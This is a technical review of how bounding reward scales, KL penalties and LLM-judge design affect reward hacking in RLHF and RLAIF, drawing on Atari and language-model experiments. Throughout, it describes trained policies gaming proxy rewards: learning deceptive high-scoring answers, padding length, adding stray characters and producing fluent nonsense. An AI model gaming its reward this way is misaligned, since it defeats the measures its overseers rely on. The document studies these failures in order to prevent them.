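Designers use a KL penalty because they hope scores are reliable near the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the penalty can fail completely if a few scores are wrong by enormous amounts. They treat the score as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score and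 a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet be no better than the reference policy.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1 ÷ t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that writes such answers 1 percent of the time raises its average score by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Errors above a million are rarer, but writing them once in 100,000 answers gives the same gain at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. For a fixed gain, the KL penalty therefore becomes negligible as the errors become more extreme. If the chance were e^−t instead, a gain of 10 points would require a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

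On a scale from −1 to 1, a policy can't greatly raise its average reward through overrated answers that it almost never writes. An answer that it writes once in 100,000 times can raise the average by at most 0.00002, however badly the judge overrates it. To gain much, the policy has to write overrated answers often, which moves it measurably away from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues therefore name a bounded reward as one way to prevent this failure.

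The bound has to apply to each score. If the designer passes the average score through a function with a fixed maximum, a few enormous scores can still bring the result close to that maximum with almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also warn that clipping can be harmful when the objective really has extreme values, as in stock trading.

It isn't clear how often this failure would occur without a bound. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched for unusually high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. They did not find the problem that a bound would solve in this reward model, though a stronger search might find worse cases.

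Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error isn't heavy-tailed and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit. But real errors probably aren't independent. Suppose a judge correctly scores good answers at 0.8. Mediocre answers have a true value of 0.2, but the judge gives half of them 1 and the rest −0.6, so its scores for them are correct on average. A policy that maximizes the score will write the mediocre answers that get 1. Kwa and colleagues give a similar example with unbounded scores, but the same problem occurs when scores are bounded.

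### What a bound guarantees

A bound on the score does limit how far the average score can move. The argument, which Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, sets out for any bounded reward, takes two steps. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. Shifting a probability of d from answers scored −1 to answers scored 1 raises the average by 2d, so the gain is at most twice this distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that the distance is at most √(KL ÷ 2). Therefore

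gain in expected reward ≤ 2 × √(KL ÷ 2) = √(2 × KL).

At a KL divergence of 0.02, the average score can rise by at most 0.2, and at 0.5 by at most 1. At 2, the limit equals the full width of the scale, so beyond that point only the scale itself limits the increase. A policy can easily reach this divergence. For example, sampling 20 answers from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score can produce a divergence of about 2.

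Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic because the last layer of a typical reward model can output any number. But a prompted judge with a fixed rating scale does produce bounded rewards. If the true reward is also on a scale from −1 to 1, the same limit applies to how far it can rise or fall, so at a KL divergence of 0.02 it can't fall by more than 0.2.

A bounded reward also limits how much training can favor one answer over another. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights answers by e^(reward ÷ β). Since two scores can differ by at most 2, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the best-scored answer over the worst-scored one by at most e^(2 ÷ β). That is about 7.4 when β is 1 and about 485 million when β is 0.1.

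The same reward bound can offer strong protection against exploitation or almost none, depending on β. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain flawed answer once in a million times, and the judge scores that answer 1 and every other answer 0. At β = 1, the best policy writes the flawed answer about three times in a million. At β = 0.1 it does so 2 percent of the time, and at β = 0.05, 99.8 percent of the time.

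Actual training may not reach this optimum. In tests on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO gained considerably less reward than the theoretical maximum at the same KL divergence. However, the limits assume a single score per answer. If a judge scores each of 50 steps from −1 to 1, undiscounted returns can differ by 100, and the limit on the odds rises to e^(100 ÷ β).

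Neither limit depends on whether the judge is any good. A judge that gave every answer the exact opposite of its true value would satisfy both. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a formula that makes this precise. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the change in expected true reward equals

Cov(true reward, e^(proxy ÷ β) ÷ average of e^(proxy ÷ β)),

where the covariance and the average are over answers from the reference policy. The change is positive if the answers with the highest scores tend to be better than average, and negative if they tend to be worse. Bounding the proxy limits how much weight any answer can get and therefore how far the true reward can move. It does not determine whether the true reward rises or falls. A bound limits the size of an error, not its direction.

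### When high scores usually go with good answers

Training on a judge's scores often helps at first, because good answers usually get high scores. But a high correlation between score and quality under the reference policy doesn't guarantee that the benefit will last.

Suppose 49 percent of the reference policy's answers are poor, with a true value and a score of −0.5, and 50 percent are good, with 0.5 for both. The remaining 1 percent are deceptive: their true value is −1, but the judge gives them 1. The correlation between score and true value is 0.92. These are the best policies for different KL weights:

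| β | Poor | Good | Deceptive | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 26% | 72% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 84% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 80% | 19% | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0.87 | −0.62 |

The average score rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then collapses. Early on, the policy mainly replaces poor answers with good ones. Once few poor answers remain, higher scores have to come from deception. A designer might well miss the problem beforehand, because a random sample of 100 reference answers has a 37 percent chance of containing no deceptive ones, in which case the judge would look perfect.

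Laidlaw and colleagues built their theory around this breakdown. They require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, which plays the same role as the reference policy. They define reward hacking as doing worse on the true reward than the base policy. This is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition, because a reversal between two policies that both improve on the base policy doesn't count.

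Their main theorem gives a minimum for the change in true reward, with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

change in true reward ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (new probability ÷ old probability) − 1 under the new policy. Correlation therefore protects against exploitation only while the policy stays close enough to the behaviour on which the designer measured the correlation. In the invented example, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.26 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 0.64, and the actual loss is 0.62.

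The chi-squared divergence is more sensitive to rare behaviour than the KL divergence. When an answer becomes 75 times as likely, its contribution to χ² grows with that ratio, but its contribution to the KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm, about 4.3. A policy can therefore make a rare exploit much more likely while incurring only a small KL penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the theory in five settings, including the tomato world, a traffic simulator and a language model trained on a small reward model's scores. In every setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet training without a penalty produced a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, average speed was the proxy for short commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone else waited.

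How much a penalty helped depended on its form. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the action probabilities, but it eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The base policy's true reward was about −72,600. A KL penalty on actions gave about −73,400 even at its best setting. A chi-squared penalty on both the situations reached and the actions taken raised the true reward to about −47,600.

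## Measurements of the scores that language models give

A policy can exploit only the errors that its judge makes, and researchers can look for these errors before training. They have the judge rate the same answers on different scales, with different labels, and more than once, and they compare its ratings with people's. These tests also show how much of a scale from −1 to 1 the judge uses.

### From ten probabilities to one reward

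In standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward model usually learns from answers that the policy wrote before training, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, introduced direct RLAIF, in which the language model itself rates every new answer during training. It works as follows:

1. A program shows the judge a request and an answer and asks for a score from 1 to 10. The prompt for summaries describes 1 as awful and 10 as perfect, and leaves the scores in between undefined.
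2. The program reads the probability that the judge gives to each of the ten scores, and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. This gives the expected score.
4. It maps the expected score onto the range from −1 to 1.

With a straight-line conversion, the last step is

reward = 2 × (expected score − 1) ÷ 9 − 1.

Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 6, 7 and 8. The expected score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1, and the reward is about 0.36. For a second answer, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the expected score is 7.3 and the reward is 0.40. If the program had used only the most likely score, both answers would have scored 7, and the learner would have received the same reward for each.

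The average also hides how widely the possible scores are spread. A judge that gives equal probability to 1 and 10 produces an expected score of 5.5, and so does one that gives equal probability to 5 and 6. The learner receives a reward of 0 in both cases, although the first answer may be either excellent or terrible.

Lee and colleagues tested direct RLAIF with PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three Google models in their experiments, as both the judge and the initial policy. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries 74 percent of the time over those of a supervised baseline trained only on example summaries. A statistical correction for summary length reduced this to 65 percent. In conversations where the assistant was supposed to be helpful, evaluators preferred the trained policy to the initial policy 66 percent of the time.

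Lee and colleagues also compared direct RLAIF with standard RLAIF, using the same small model to choose between summaries. Evaluators preferred the direct version 60 percent of the time, or 56 percent after the length correction. The study did not compare the range from −1 to 1 with any other range. The better results could come from skipping the separate reward model, so they are not evidence that the bound helped.

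In theory, the bound did little to restrain this policy. Lee and colleagues weighted the reward at 0.95 and the KL penalty at 0.05, equivalent to a β of about 0.053. At that setting, the best policy could multiply the odds of a top-rated answer over a bottom-rated one by up to e³⁸, or more than ten thousand trillion.

### Ratings that fill only part of the scale

A judge rarely has to use the full range of scores that the prompt allows. If it scores every answer between 6 and 9, the rewards run from about 0.11 to 0.78, which covers one third of the scale from −1 to 1.

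The effect of a narrower range of scores depends on the training method. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a uniformly narrower range does not change the advantages. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and no such division, the narrower range reduces the largest possible multiplier on the odds between two answers from about 485 million to nearly 800. The policy therefore stays much closer to the reference policy than it would if the scores spanned the nominal range.

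If the same judge rates every step of an episode, even its lowest rating is a positive reward, so an agent can again collect more reward by delaying the end of the episode.

Stretching the ratings so that 6 becomes −1 and 9 becomes 1 would fix both problems, as long as the ratings stay in that range. A later answer rated 3 would get −3, unless the program clips it to −1, the same reward as a 6. Stretching also enlarges the judge's random errors, and amplifying small score differences can itself affect training.

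Some judges use the full range but very few values within it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate how well an answer followed a safety rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't report exact counts, but in most cases the model returned 0, 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie.

They replaced the question with a choice between "Yes", "No" and "Irrelevant", and used

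score = P(Yes) − P(No),

which lies between −1 and 1. Probabilities of 0.7 for "Yes", 0.1 for "No" and 0.2 for "Irrelevant" give a score of 0.6. The third option was necessary because the model's choice between "Yes" and "No" fluctuated when a rule had nothing to do with the conversation, such as a rule about animal protection applied to a question about cybercrime. With the extra option, most of the probability goes to "Irrelevant" and the score stays near zero.

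The new scores for two answers can differ widely or very slightly. In one example, two models imitated a sarcastic sitcom character. Their scores differed by 1.76 out of a possible 2 on a rule against rudeness, but by only 0.011 on a rule against explicit sexual content, which both had followed.

P(Yes) − P(No) measures how sure the model is that an answer follows the rule, not how well the answer follows it. An answer that clearly meets the rule by a small margin can score almost 1, leaving little room for a better answer to score higher. A score of zero can mean either that the rule is irrelevant or that the model is evenly divided between Yes and No. Li, Gao and colleagues used the scores to decide which of two answers was better, then trained a reward model on those decisions. Their experiments varied the choice of rules, so they don't show how much this scoring method contributed.

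### Changing the width of the scale

A designer can convert a rating to a new scale in code or ask the judge to rate on that scale directly. Converting the rating keeps the order of the answers, but asking the judge to use a different scale may change it, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They asked six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B) to rate the same material from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. All the models could use fractions, so the wider scales did not allow finer distinctions.

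The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater is consistently more generous. On toxic statements, each language model's ratings on the three scales agreed closely after conversion to a common range, with an average ICC of 0.949. On open-ended answers to questions, the average was only 0.740; Llama's ICC was 0.868 and Mistral's was 0.479.

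Twelve graduate students also rated 150 items on all three scales, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The table shows how well the judges' average rating agreed with the students' average:

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| Toxic statements | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
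| Summaries | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended answers | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall, but the differences between kinds of items are much larger than the differences between scales. With 25 items per row, the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The weak result for the 0-to-10 scale may also come partly from the students, who had to use that scale too. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while agreement among the judges rose slightly.

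None of these scales includes negative numbers. A judge might behave differently if prompted for a value between −1 and 1, so it seems safer to ask for ratings on a tested scale and convert them in code.

### Changing the labels and the wording

Most rating prompts attach descriptions to the numbers, such as "5 = excellent". If a judge follows the descriptions, it shouldn't matter which number goes with which description. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then subtracted each reversed rating from 6 and counted how often the result matched the original rating.

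Judges do not always repeat their ratings, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from their output. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the original prompt twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline. When rating summaries, GPT-4o mini gave the same rating 90.1 percent of the time under the same prompt but 65.2 percent of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2 and 81.9 percent. The largest drop was for Gemma 4 31B on a ten-point scale, from 95.6 to 62.3 percent.

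The test covered seven judges and five benchmarks, including 1,600 summaries and 2,780 answers to varied tasks. Reversal reduced agreement below the baseline in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. In 25 of them, the drop exceeded two percentage points and its confidence interval excluded zero. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had bigger drops than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks, so a larger model was not necessarily better.

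Reversing the numbering would not harm a policy trained on group-relative advantages if it moved all ratings by the same amount. Exact-match agreement can't distinguish such a shift from a change in order, so Kim and colleagues also compared how the systems that had written the answers ranked under each numbering. On the varied tasks, five judges ranked the systems the same way under both. GPT-4o mini's two rankings correlated at only 0.286, so its ranking depended heavily on the numbering.

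Most judges were more stable when they checked whether a summary's claims followed from the source text than when they rated coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it has something definite to check. They treat this as a hypothesis, partly because safety ratings were also unstable despite fairly explicit criteria.

Averaging the two directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but by at most 0.04 on a rank correlation. Gemma's accuracy at choosing the better of two answers rose from 82.8 to 85.9 percent on one benchmark. Part of that gain may come from fewer ties, because the average of two whole-number ratings can fall on a half point. The method doubles the number of calls to the judge.

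The order of the score descriptions also affects the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges treat a list of score descriptions somewhat like a multiple-choice question and favor options in certain positions. When one prompt asked for ratings on several criteria, the order of the criteria also shifted the scores. A few random reorderings reduced the error for most models, but improved agreement with people mainly for models with a strong bias. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes also varying the symbols that stand for the scores and the score attached to a reference answer in the prompt.

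Instructions and examples can have larger effects than the numbering of the scale. Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2 L, the largest of their three models, a few thousand pairs of summaries and measured how often it chose the same summary as people did. More detailed instructions raised agreement from 76.1 to 77.4 percent. Adding eight worked examples to those instructions reduced it to 69.8 percent.

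### Asking more than once

In tests by Kim and colleagues, judges repeated their exact rating between 64.3 and 97.7 percent of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark. A program that uses such ratings as a potential therefore needs to store them.

Averaging a language model's judgments to reduce noise can make them agree less with people's. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L write an explanation before choosing between two summaries. With one explanation at temperature 0, its choices matched people's 78.0 percent of the time. When they sampled 16 explanations and averaged the resulting preferences, agreement fell to 76.2 percent at temperature 0.3 and 72.8 percent at temperature 1.0. Using 4 samples gave almost the same results. Lee and colleagues suspect that the higher temperatures produced poorer explanations.

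Averaging repeated ratings from the same prompt doesn't remove a bias they share. If a judge always rates long answers one point too high, the average of 16 ratings of a long answer will also be one point too high. Reversing the labels or reordering the descriptions is more useful because it reverses some errors, which then partly cancel.

### Preferences that a policy can exploit

A judge's preference for some feature of an answer matters most for training when the policy can control that feature.

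Li, Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which judges favored longer and more elaborate answers. When such a judge's score is the reward, a policy can easily gain by adding material until the score stops rising. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, summaries averaged 132 characters from the supervised baseline, 164 after training on AI feedback and 161 after training on human feedback, so the pressure towards length is not unique to language-model judges.

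Both kinds of training also produced summaries with extra periods or spaces at the end, which Lee and colleagues thought might be reward hacking. A program removed these extra characters before people compared the summaries, so the win rates don't reflect any annoyance the characters would have caused.

When a language model judges two answers, their order can decide which one it chooses. Lee and colleagues swapped the order and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. This happened in 18 percent of pairs for PaLM 2 L, 21 percent for PaLM 2 S and 56 percent for PaLM 2 XS. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first answer, and the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second. These models date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to newer judges.

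The policy usually can't control where its answer appears, so this position bias doesn't encourage any particular kind of answer. It mainly makes the judge's choices less informative. Averaging the judge's preferences over the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, produces near ties in many cases where the choice depends on the order. The policy also can't control a judge's preference for certain positions in a list of score descriptions, but that preference can shift all rewards up or down and so affect whether an agent learns to make episodes longer or shorter.

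Wu and Aji (2025), cited by Li, Zhao and colleagues, found that judges favored fluent writing over factual accuracy. Training a policy on such scores can reward it for polishing an unsupported claim instead of checking it or expressing uncertainty.

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models gave unusually high scores to text they had written. This matters most when the judge and the policy start as the same model. GRPO cancels out a bonus that every answer in a group receives equally, but if answers that sound more like the judge get a larger bonus, training favors the judge's habits of phrasing. In the direct RLAIF experiment on helpful conversations, the judge was identical to the initial policy, yet people still preferred the trained policy. Self-preference evidently did not cancel out the benefit of training there, though the experiment did not measure how strong the self-preference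 was.

Li, Zhao and colleagues give no effect sizes for the preferences they cite. A designer can measure how strong these preferences are in a particular judge, for example by adding a redundant sentence to a sample of answers and recording the change in score.

### Agreement with people and success in training

A judge's scores can correlate well with people's ratings overall and still train a policy toward worse answers. Suppose people rate two answers to an easy question 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question 0.2 and 0.1. The judge gives 0.8 and 0.9 to the first pair, and 0.1 and 0.2 to the second. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.96, because both are much higher for the easy question. But GRPO compares answers to the same question, and the judge scores the worse answer higher in both pairs.

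In the results of Li, Zhao and colleagues, the overall agreement of 0.853 combines strong agreement on sentence similarity with weak agreement on summaries and open-ended answers, where a designer is more likely to need a judge. A small average error can also be misleading. On open-ended answers rated from 0 to 5, the judges' average differed from the students' by only 8.5 percent of the scale, less than on sentence similarity, but the ICC was 0.517, compared with 0.905 for sentence similarity. When good and bad answers all get similar ratings, a judge can be close to people's ratings on every answer without ranking the answers well.

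Even a test on pairs of answers to the same request may not predict the results of training. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on AI feedback that differed only in the judge's prompt. The judge's choices matched people's 76.1 percent of the time with a simple prompt and 78.0 percent with a detailed one. The reward models trained on those choices were 77.9 percent accurate for the simple prompt and 74.2 percent for the detailed one. People preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after correction for length. The less accurate reward model therefore produced the better policy, although a comparison of two policies can't establish a general rule.

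PaLM 2 XS, a small judge, agreed with people on only 62.7 percent of summary pairs, which might have led a designer to reject it. Yet when it supplied rewards directly, in direct RLAIF, people preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 74 percent of the time. Some other judges agree well with a stronger judge and still train bad policies.

These agreement tests all use a fixed set of answers, none written by a policy trained on the judge's scores, so they can miss rare answers that the judge scores too highly. To find such answers, a designer has to train a policy on the scores for a while and have people, or another independent measure, assess what it writes.

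## Training experiments that vary the reward scale

Researchers began limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 when training agents to play video games, before language models supplied rewards. The limit solved an engineering problem but created a smaller one.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a separate deep Q-network (DQN) for each of 49 Atari 2600 games, using the same learning rate and other settings for all of them. A DQN takes the screen image as input and predicts the return from each possible action. Scores vary greatly between games, so Mnih and colleagues clipped positive rewards at 1 and negative rewards at −1 during training.

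A fixed learning rate multiplies every correction to the network. If one game awards single points and another awards thousands, the prediction errors in the second game are about a thousand times larger, so a learning rate that suits one game is far too large or too small for the other. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, showed that the problem is worse in the lower layers of the network, where corrections grow with the square of the scale, so doubling all the rewards quadruples them.

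Clipping removes differences in reward size. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns 25, but both rewards become 1. An agent trained on clipped rewards therefore maximizes how often it scores rather than its total score. Clipping makes no difference in Pong, where every reward is already −1, 0 or 1. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards regardless of their size suits the design of many Atari games, which helps explain why clipping worked so well there.

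The return can also vary between games even when each reward is limited, because some games award points much more often than others. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical size of the corrections in 57 games. Across all but the most extreme 5 percent of games, these sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and almost four with it.

### Rescaling the targets instead

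van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called Pop-Art that leaves the rewards alone and rescales what the network has to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training targets, and the network predicts a normalized value g. The program converts this back into game points:

prediction = σ × g + μ.

Whenever μ and σ change, the program adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in points stay the same. For example, if g is 0.5, σ is 100 and μ is 200, the prediction is 250. New data then raise σ to 200 and μ to 300. Without the adjustment, the prediction would jump to 400, although the agent has learned nothing new about this situation. The adjustment changes g to −0.25, which keeps the prediction at 250.

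The running statistics also limit the magnitude of the normalized targets to at most √((1 − b) ÷ b), where b is the weight of the newest observation. With b = 0.0001, the limit is about 100, whatever the game's scores. Pop-Art applies this limit without changing which way of playing is best.

When Pop-Art replaced clipping, the sizes of the corrections spanned less than two orders of magnitude. The agent also played differently. In Ms. Pac-Man it learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot the mothership quickly and move on to the next level, which earns many points at once, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved. The clipped agent still scored more at Time Pilot in the long run. van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead.

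The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4 percentage points on a scale where 100 is human performance, so clipping made little difference in a typical game. The mean difference was 34 points because clipping had greatly reduced performance in a few games.

Adaptive rescaling made a bigger difference when one network played every game. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent using PopArt rescaling reached a median of 110 percent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 percent with the original rewards. Without PopArt, the agent barely reached 60 percent with clipped rewards and scored close to zero with the original ones.

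*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested the scale directly by multiplying all the rewards in a small game called Catch by a constant. The learner was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO that also uses a critic. These are the average scores from 12 runs, after dividing the constant back out:

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
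| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, but it affected whether this learner found a good one. Pop-Art helped when the rewards were too large but not when they were too small. A fixed range such as −1 to 1 prevents the overly large rewards in the bottom row of the table, but not the overly small ones in the top row, because a judge could still use only a tiny part of the range.

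### A curve that levels off

Reward models for language models have the same difficulty as Atari scores, since their outputs have no natural ceiling. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of transforming these outputs. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives the policy

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x).

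Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's answer, and r_ref is its score for an answer that the reference policy wrote to the same prompt. The shaped reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's answer beats the reference answer, so it lies between 0 and 1. A gap r − r_ref of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98 and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. Raising the gap from 0 to 2 therefore adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02.

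Fu and colleagues bound the reward to help the critic, which PPO trains by minimizing its squared prediction error. A few huge rewards dominate that error and make the critic's predictions unreliable. The advantages then become unreliable too, and the policy makes large, poorly directed updates. In their training runs, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

The flattening is meant to reduce the policy's incentive to reach very high scores, which are less trustworthy. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's implied preference for the policy's answers with the judgments of a separate model, DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together at first, but less closely once the reward model's preference exceeded about 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of only 1.4 points.

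They also proved a theorem about the variance of the return. For rewards between −1 and 1, a standard inequality turns the limit of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) on the return into a limit on its variance:

1 ÷ (1 − γ)².

The theorem is correct, but at these experiments' setting of γ = 0.999 its limit is one million, which is too loose to be of much use. If an answer gets a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, and we ignore the KL penalty, the same inequality gives a much more useful limit of 0.25. Both versions apply to any bounded reward, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer a sigmoid to another bounded function.

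Fu and colleagues tested a bound more directly by capping the raw reward, for example by replacing every score above 5 with 5. Lower caps reduced reward hacking. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced it, and although this lowered the reward model's scores, the judge preferred the policy's answers more often. They set no matching floor, so the test supports an upper limit but doesn't show that a lower limit is needed.

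### Why one bounded reward failed and another worked

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. Fu and colleagues first trained it on good example answers, which gave them the supervised model that served as both starting point and reference. They then trained it with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the better of two answers about 70 percent of the time. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy with the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts. The win rates in the table include a correction for answer length:

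| Reward given to the policy | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Raw score ÷ running deviation, after subtracting the running mean | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Score clipped to running mean ± one deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid of centred score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
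| Sigmoid of centred score (PAR) | **70.8%** | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score badly degraded the policies' responses. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one policy wrote about "celestial gardens" and other impressive-sounding nonsense. Another, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

Clipping did no better, although it limits the reward at every moment. Fu and colleagues did not test why, but one possible explanation, based on the formulas, is that the clipping window moves with the running mean. If the mean is 0 and the deviation is 1, an answer that scores 6 receives a reward of only 1. Once the policy has learned to write better-scoring answers and the mean has risen to 5, the same answer receives the full 6. The limit therefore slows the policy's progress toward higher rewards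 but doesn't stop it, and the critic still has to predict ever larger rewards.

Rescaling by the minimum and maximum scores seen so far keeps every reward between 0 and 1, but it shrinks the differences between rewards as new extremes appear. A 1-point improvement in score raises the reward by 0.1 when scores have ranged from −5 to 5, but by only 0.05 once they have ranged from −5 to 15. The KL penalty stays the same size, so it becomes relatively stronger as the policy finds more extreme answers. This could explain much of the method's success, but testing that would require varying the KL penalty separately.

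PAR computes the reward relative to reference answers, which stay fixed during training. One reference answer worked about as well as ten, but an ordinary sigmoid of the raw score, which uses none, did much worse. If typical scores start at 3, for example, the uncentred sigmoid is already nearly flat, and an improvement raises the reward by less than a fifth of what it would at zero.

A fixed bound did not guarantee success either. One curve that Fu and colleagues tried, a steep sigmoid centered 3 points above the reference answer, gave very little reward for early improvements and then rose abruptly. The policy improved slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward model, even though its reward stayed between 0 and 1.

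Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) designed the log-sigmoid method in the table for combining several rewards. It subtracts a high reference value from the answer's score and takes the logarithm of the sigmoid of the gap. The reference value is the 85th percentile of a bell curve fitted to the reference scores. The result is always below 0 and has no lower limit. A gap of 4 gives −0.02 and a gap of −4 gives −4.02, so the curve flattens for good answers and keeps falling for worse ones. Suppose one answer has a gap of 4 for helpfulness and −4 for safety, and another has 0 for both. Adding ordinary sigmoids gives 1 for each answer. Adding log-sigmoids gives −4.04 for the uneven answer and −1.39 for the even one, so a high score on one reward can't make up for a very low score on another.

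That property is of little use when there is only one reward to transform. The log-sigmoid policy got worse during training but did not collapse. On MT-Bench, another test, it still scored 4.8 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for the supervised model.

### How far the benefit of the sigmoid extends

PAR mainly protects against training for too long. Fu and colleagues state that it adds little to the win rate of the best checkpoint, the best version of the policy saved during training. A designer who stopped training on raw scores at the right moment could do nearly as well, but that moment is hard to recognize without outside evaluations, and PAR makes the timing less important. When training continued for a second pass through the data, the policy trained with minimum-maximum rescaling got worse, while the PAR policy stayed about as good.

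The theory of KL penalties also suggests that PAR mostly delays the problem rather than removing it. The penalty's weight was only 0.005, so the best policy can shift the odds between two answers by a factor of up to e²⁰⁰, and the bound hardly restrains it. PAR seems to have helped by making the learner move towards that policy more slowly and steadily.

In further experiments on a different set of conversations, PAR's benefit depended on the base model and the training method. With PPO and raw scores, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B's also collapsed, while PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base never collapsed, even with raw scores. Fu and colleagues suggest that this model's earlier training may have made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

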